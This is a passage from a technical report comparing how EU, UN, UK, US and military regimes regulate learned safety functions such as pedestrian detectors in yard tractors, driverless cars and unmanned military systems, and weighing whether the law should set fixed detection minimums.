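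The regulation gives precise figures for some machines, such as hand-loaded metal presses whose moving parts can travel more than 6 millimetres at over 30 millimetres a second, but it has no figure for the reliability of a pedestrian detector. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the machine must come as close as possible. A detector that is good enough in 2027 might therefore be inadequate for a new machine a few years later. The notified body has to judge the limits that the manufacturer proposed, and it can do this properly only if the manufacturer shows how it derived them.

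Retraining can alter a model's response to any input, but regular retraining that the manufacturer planned from the start is not a "substantial modification" under the regulation. The term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create or increase a risk, and that require new protective measures of certain kinds. A buyer should ask whether the certificate covers later versions of the model, and who decides when the notified body must repeat its assessment.

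### The AI Act and the gap until 2028

The EU's AI Act would have applied its own requirements for "high-risk" AI systems to some machines, alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, instead requires the Commission to write those requirements into Annex III, and they must apply from 2 August 2028. The *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy lists what they will cover, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

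For about 18 months, manufacturers may need a notified body to assess a learned safety function before machinery law contains detailed requirements on its training data. In the meantime, they can use standards written for the AI Act, which offer more help than the machinery standards they already use. In April 2026, European standards committees and consultants were finishing a review of around 670 of these machinery standards, and members of the Commission's expert group heard concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements, especially on AI and cybersecurity.

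The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count an AI system as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Failure includes false negatives, false positives and late outputs, so a network that works exactly as built but misses a person would have failed in the legal sense. ISO 26262 would not count this as a malfunction, and ISO 21448 exists partly to fill that gap.

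Under the same test, the planner that steers a yard tractor would be a safety component even if its maker intended it only to save time. But the AI Act classifies the planner as high-risk only if the machine also falls into a category that can require third-party assessment. The UK government, whose memorandum the Northern Irish department reproduces, currently expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions.

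### Oxa's certified tractor

Two trade publications reported on 9 December 2026 that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification group, had certified a driverless terminal tractor under the new regulation. The British company Oxa developed the tractor's driving system. Terminal tractors move trailers around ports and logistics yards, so the certified vehicle is a real counterpart to the yard tractor in earlier sections.

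Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, reports that TÜV SÜD assessed the tractor's obstacle perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity. According to Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026), Oxa takes responsibility as manufacturer for the complete vehicle, including the parts it did not build. This closes a gap that often worries buyers, where the vehicle maker and the software supplier blame each other for an accident.

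TÜV SÜD describes the tractor as the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions. Paul Newman, Oxa's chief executive, told Browning that it was "a world-first for Physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines. TÜV SÜD's statement covers only its own certificates, so it does not establish Newman's broader claim.

Neither article reports a tolerable accident rate, a limit on missed detections, the number of test hours, or the speeds and weather that the certificate covers. They also do not state whether a conventional sensor can stop the tractor when the learned system fails, or whether the model keeps learning in service. The certificate shows that an independent body examined and accepted the learned functions, but a port operator cannot tell from the articles how likely the tractor is to miss a worker crouching beside a trailer at dusk.

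The certificate applies to one specified vehicle configuration. Oxa says its system can also be fitted to existing vehicles. However, a tractor with weaker brakes would have to detect people from farther away, and a different camera height would change every image. The operator remains responsible for assessing the risks at each site, where the detector may fail more often than it did in the manufacturer's tests.

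The first tractors are on their way to Dubai, where a joint venture will use them in port operations, so their early safety record will come from outside the EU. A good record in dry heat and strong sun would be weak evidence that they are safe in a wet winter in a northern European port.

### Driverless cars on public roads

Lawmakers have used the human driver as the natural baseline for road vehicles. *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, a German trade report from Autohaus, describes an agreement among UN members on approval rules that require automated cars to be at least as safe as a human. The report describes the demands on the cars' driving ability as modest. The UN's wider method for assessing automated driving combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with track tests, tests in traffic and monitoring in service.

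Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter human benchmark. It requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and for safer roads overall. Accident statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car as safe as the average driver could still be less safe than a careful one.

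The United States has traditionally relied on manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. No federal official has to approve a model or accept its safety case before it goes on sale, but the federal regulator can investigate afterwards and order a recall. States decide whether driverless vehicles may use their roads. California, for example, requires separate permits for testing and deployment.

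An authority cannot check a comparison with human drivers by watching a car drive, because the RAND Corporation calculated that this would take 275 million fatality-free miles. It must rely on the developer's argument, tests of selected situations and what happens after release. The comparison also does not specify how good the detector must be, so engineers still have to divide up the tolerable rate and work out detection distances.

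### The US guide for unmanned military systems

In military projects, the organisation that wants the vehicle usually also accepts its risks. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) updates a 2007 guide and covers unmanned systems on land, at sea and in the air. It contains 36 short rules, called precepts, of three kinds. The last column below paraphrases the precepts that matter most for learned functions.

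| Kind of precept | Number | Precepts that bear on learned functions |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic, for programme managers | 9 | Employ unpredictable software safely and within current policy |
| Operational, for use in the field | 12 | Treat the system as unsafe until someone verifies a safe state; let the operator know when autonomous behaviours are active; let the operator switch learning off |
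| Design, for engineers | 15 | Validate newly learned behaviour before it can affect safety functions; separate safety software from the rest; minimise common-cause failures; move to a preset safe state after a serious failure |

Programmes may depart from a precept, but they should document the reason, and the official responsible for accepting the risk should review it.

The guide deals most thoroughly with systems that learn in service. It points out that if a machine learns after engineers have validated its decision logic, that validation no longer holds. It also recommends "deterministic checkpoints", at which an operator or a conventional program reviews the autonomous software's planned behaviour and can intervene. Engineers can fully verify a checkpoint run by a conventional program, so it plays the same role as the monitor in a Simplex architecture.

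The guide gives less guidance on a frozen model that misses people. It lists differences between training data and real missions as a concern, but gives no method for setting a detection limit. A programme could follow every precept and still field a carrier whose detector rarely recognises a soldier lying in long grass.

The precepts fit into the procedure in the department's existing safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, then combine the two ratings into a risk level from low to high. The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it.

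Because the failure rate of a software function is so hard to estimate, MIL-STD-882E has engineers consider how much control the software has over a hazard and how severe the harm could be, rather than rely on probability alone. These two factors determine how rigorously they must design, analyse and test the software. A learned detector that alone decides whether to brake for a person would need the most rigorous treatment, while one backed by an independent means of stopping could need somewhat less.

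This avoids putting a neural network into a fault tree, where the arithmetic is doubtful. But a rigorous process does not measure the network's miss rate, so the official who signs may accept a risk that nobody has measured. The programme should therefore also set a limit on how often the network misses people, derived as for a civilian vehicle, and measure the network against it.

The guide defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable risk for the current mode and environment. Armed weapons are unsafe during transport but acceptable when the system is engaging a target. By the same reasoning, stopping may be unsafe for a carrier under fire. The precept on preset safe states leaves the force to decide which state is safe in each phase of a mission.

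Newer policy has mostly addressed responsibility and the use of weapons. The US Department of Defense reissued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in January 2023. The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024, and NATO revised its AI strategy the same year. None of these documents sets a detection limit.

### The regimes compared

| Vehicle and regime | Who accepts the evidence | What the rules set | Numerical minimum for the learned part |
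|---|---|---|---|
| Yard tractor with a learned safety function, EU | Notified body | Outcomes, based on the manufacturer's risk assessment | None |
| Yard tractor with only conventional safety functions, EU | Usually the manufacturer | The same outcomes, without those for self-evolving systems | None |
| Driverless car, UN rules | Approval authority | At least as safe as a human, with audits and tests | None for missed people |
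| Driverless car, Great Britain | Government | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver | None in the Act |
| Driverless car, United States | Manufacturer, then state authorities where they require permits | Federal vehicle standards and state conditions | None for missed people |
| Military carrier, United States | Official whose seniority depends on the risk | Process under MIL-STD-882E, with recommended precepts | None |

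### Should the law set fixed minimums?

A fixed minimum would make it harder to adjust a target until the product passes. If a public rule had set the limits, a reviewer would have noticed at once that SMIRK's results table used a looser limit than its written requirement, or that the York lane-centring study had relaxed its required accuracy.

A common figure would also help buyers and insurers. A certificate shows that a vehicle passed, but two certified tractors may differ greatly in how often they fail to detect people. A common figure would let a port compare them, and would stop a supplier from undercutting competitors by testing less. It would also help small manufacturers that lack the staff to derive their own limit.

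The main difficulty with setting a single legal limit is that the acceptable failure rate depends on the rest of the vehicle. The yard tractor's camera model may fail 4 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour with the independent laser scanner, but only 4 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour without it. A single limit would be a hundred times too strict for the design with the scanner or a hundred times too lax for the design without it.

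The choice of unit can also change how strict a limit is. The US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles equals about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for a car averaging 30 mph. For a tractor moving at 5 m/s, the same rate per mile equals about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a stricter hourly limit, although it is not obvious that the slower vehicle needs one.

Manufacturers could also meet a fixed numerical threshold without making the vehicle safer, for example by adding easy images to the test set. Once a detector reaches the legal minimum, its maker has less reason to improve it. The Machinery Regulation, by contrast, requires manufacturers to minimise risk as far as the state of the art allows.

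These objections are strong against a universal recall figure but weaker against a fixed test for one class of vehicle. An authority could require every yard tractor to stop from the highest speed its manufacturer declares for dummies in work clothes standing, crouching and lying in its path, both in daylight and at dusk. The tractor's speed and brakes would determine the required detection distance. If the tractor stopped in time in all 300 independent trials with crouching dummies, the authority could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of crouching people under those conditions.

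That would not prove the tractor safe. If it meets 20 people an hour, a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour allows the camera model to miss only two people in a million, and showing this directly would take 1.5 million encounters without a miss. But the shorter test would keep the worst detectors out of service. For the rest of the evidence, the law could specify which numbers to report and leave their values to the manufacturer. Each manufacturer would have to publish the probability of failing to detect a person in time to stop, separately for each group of people, as well as the number of needless stops per hour and the test conditions.
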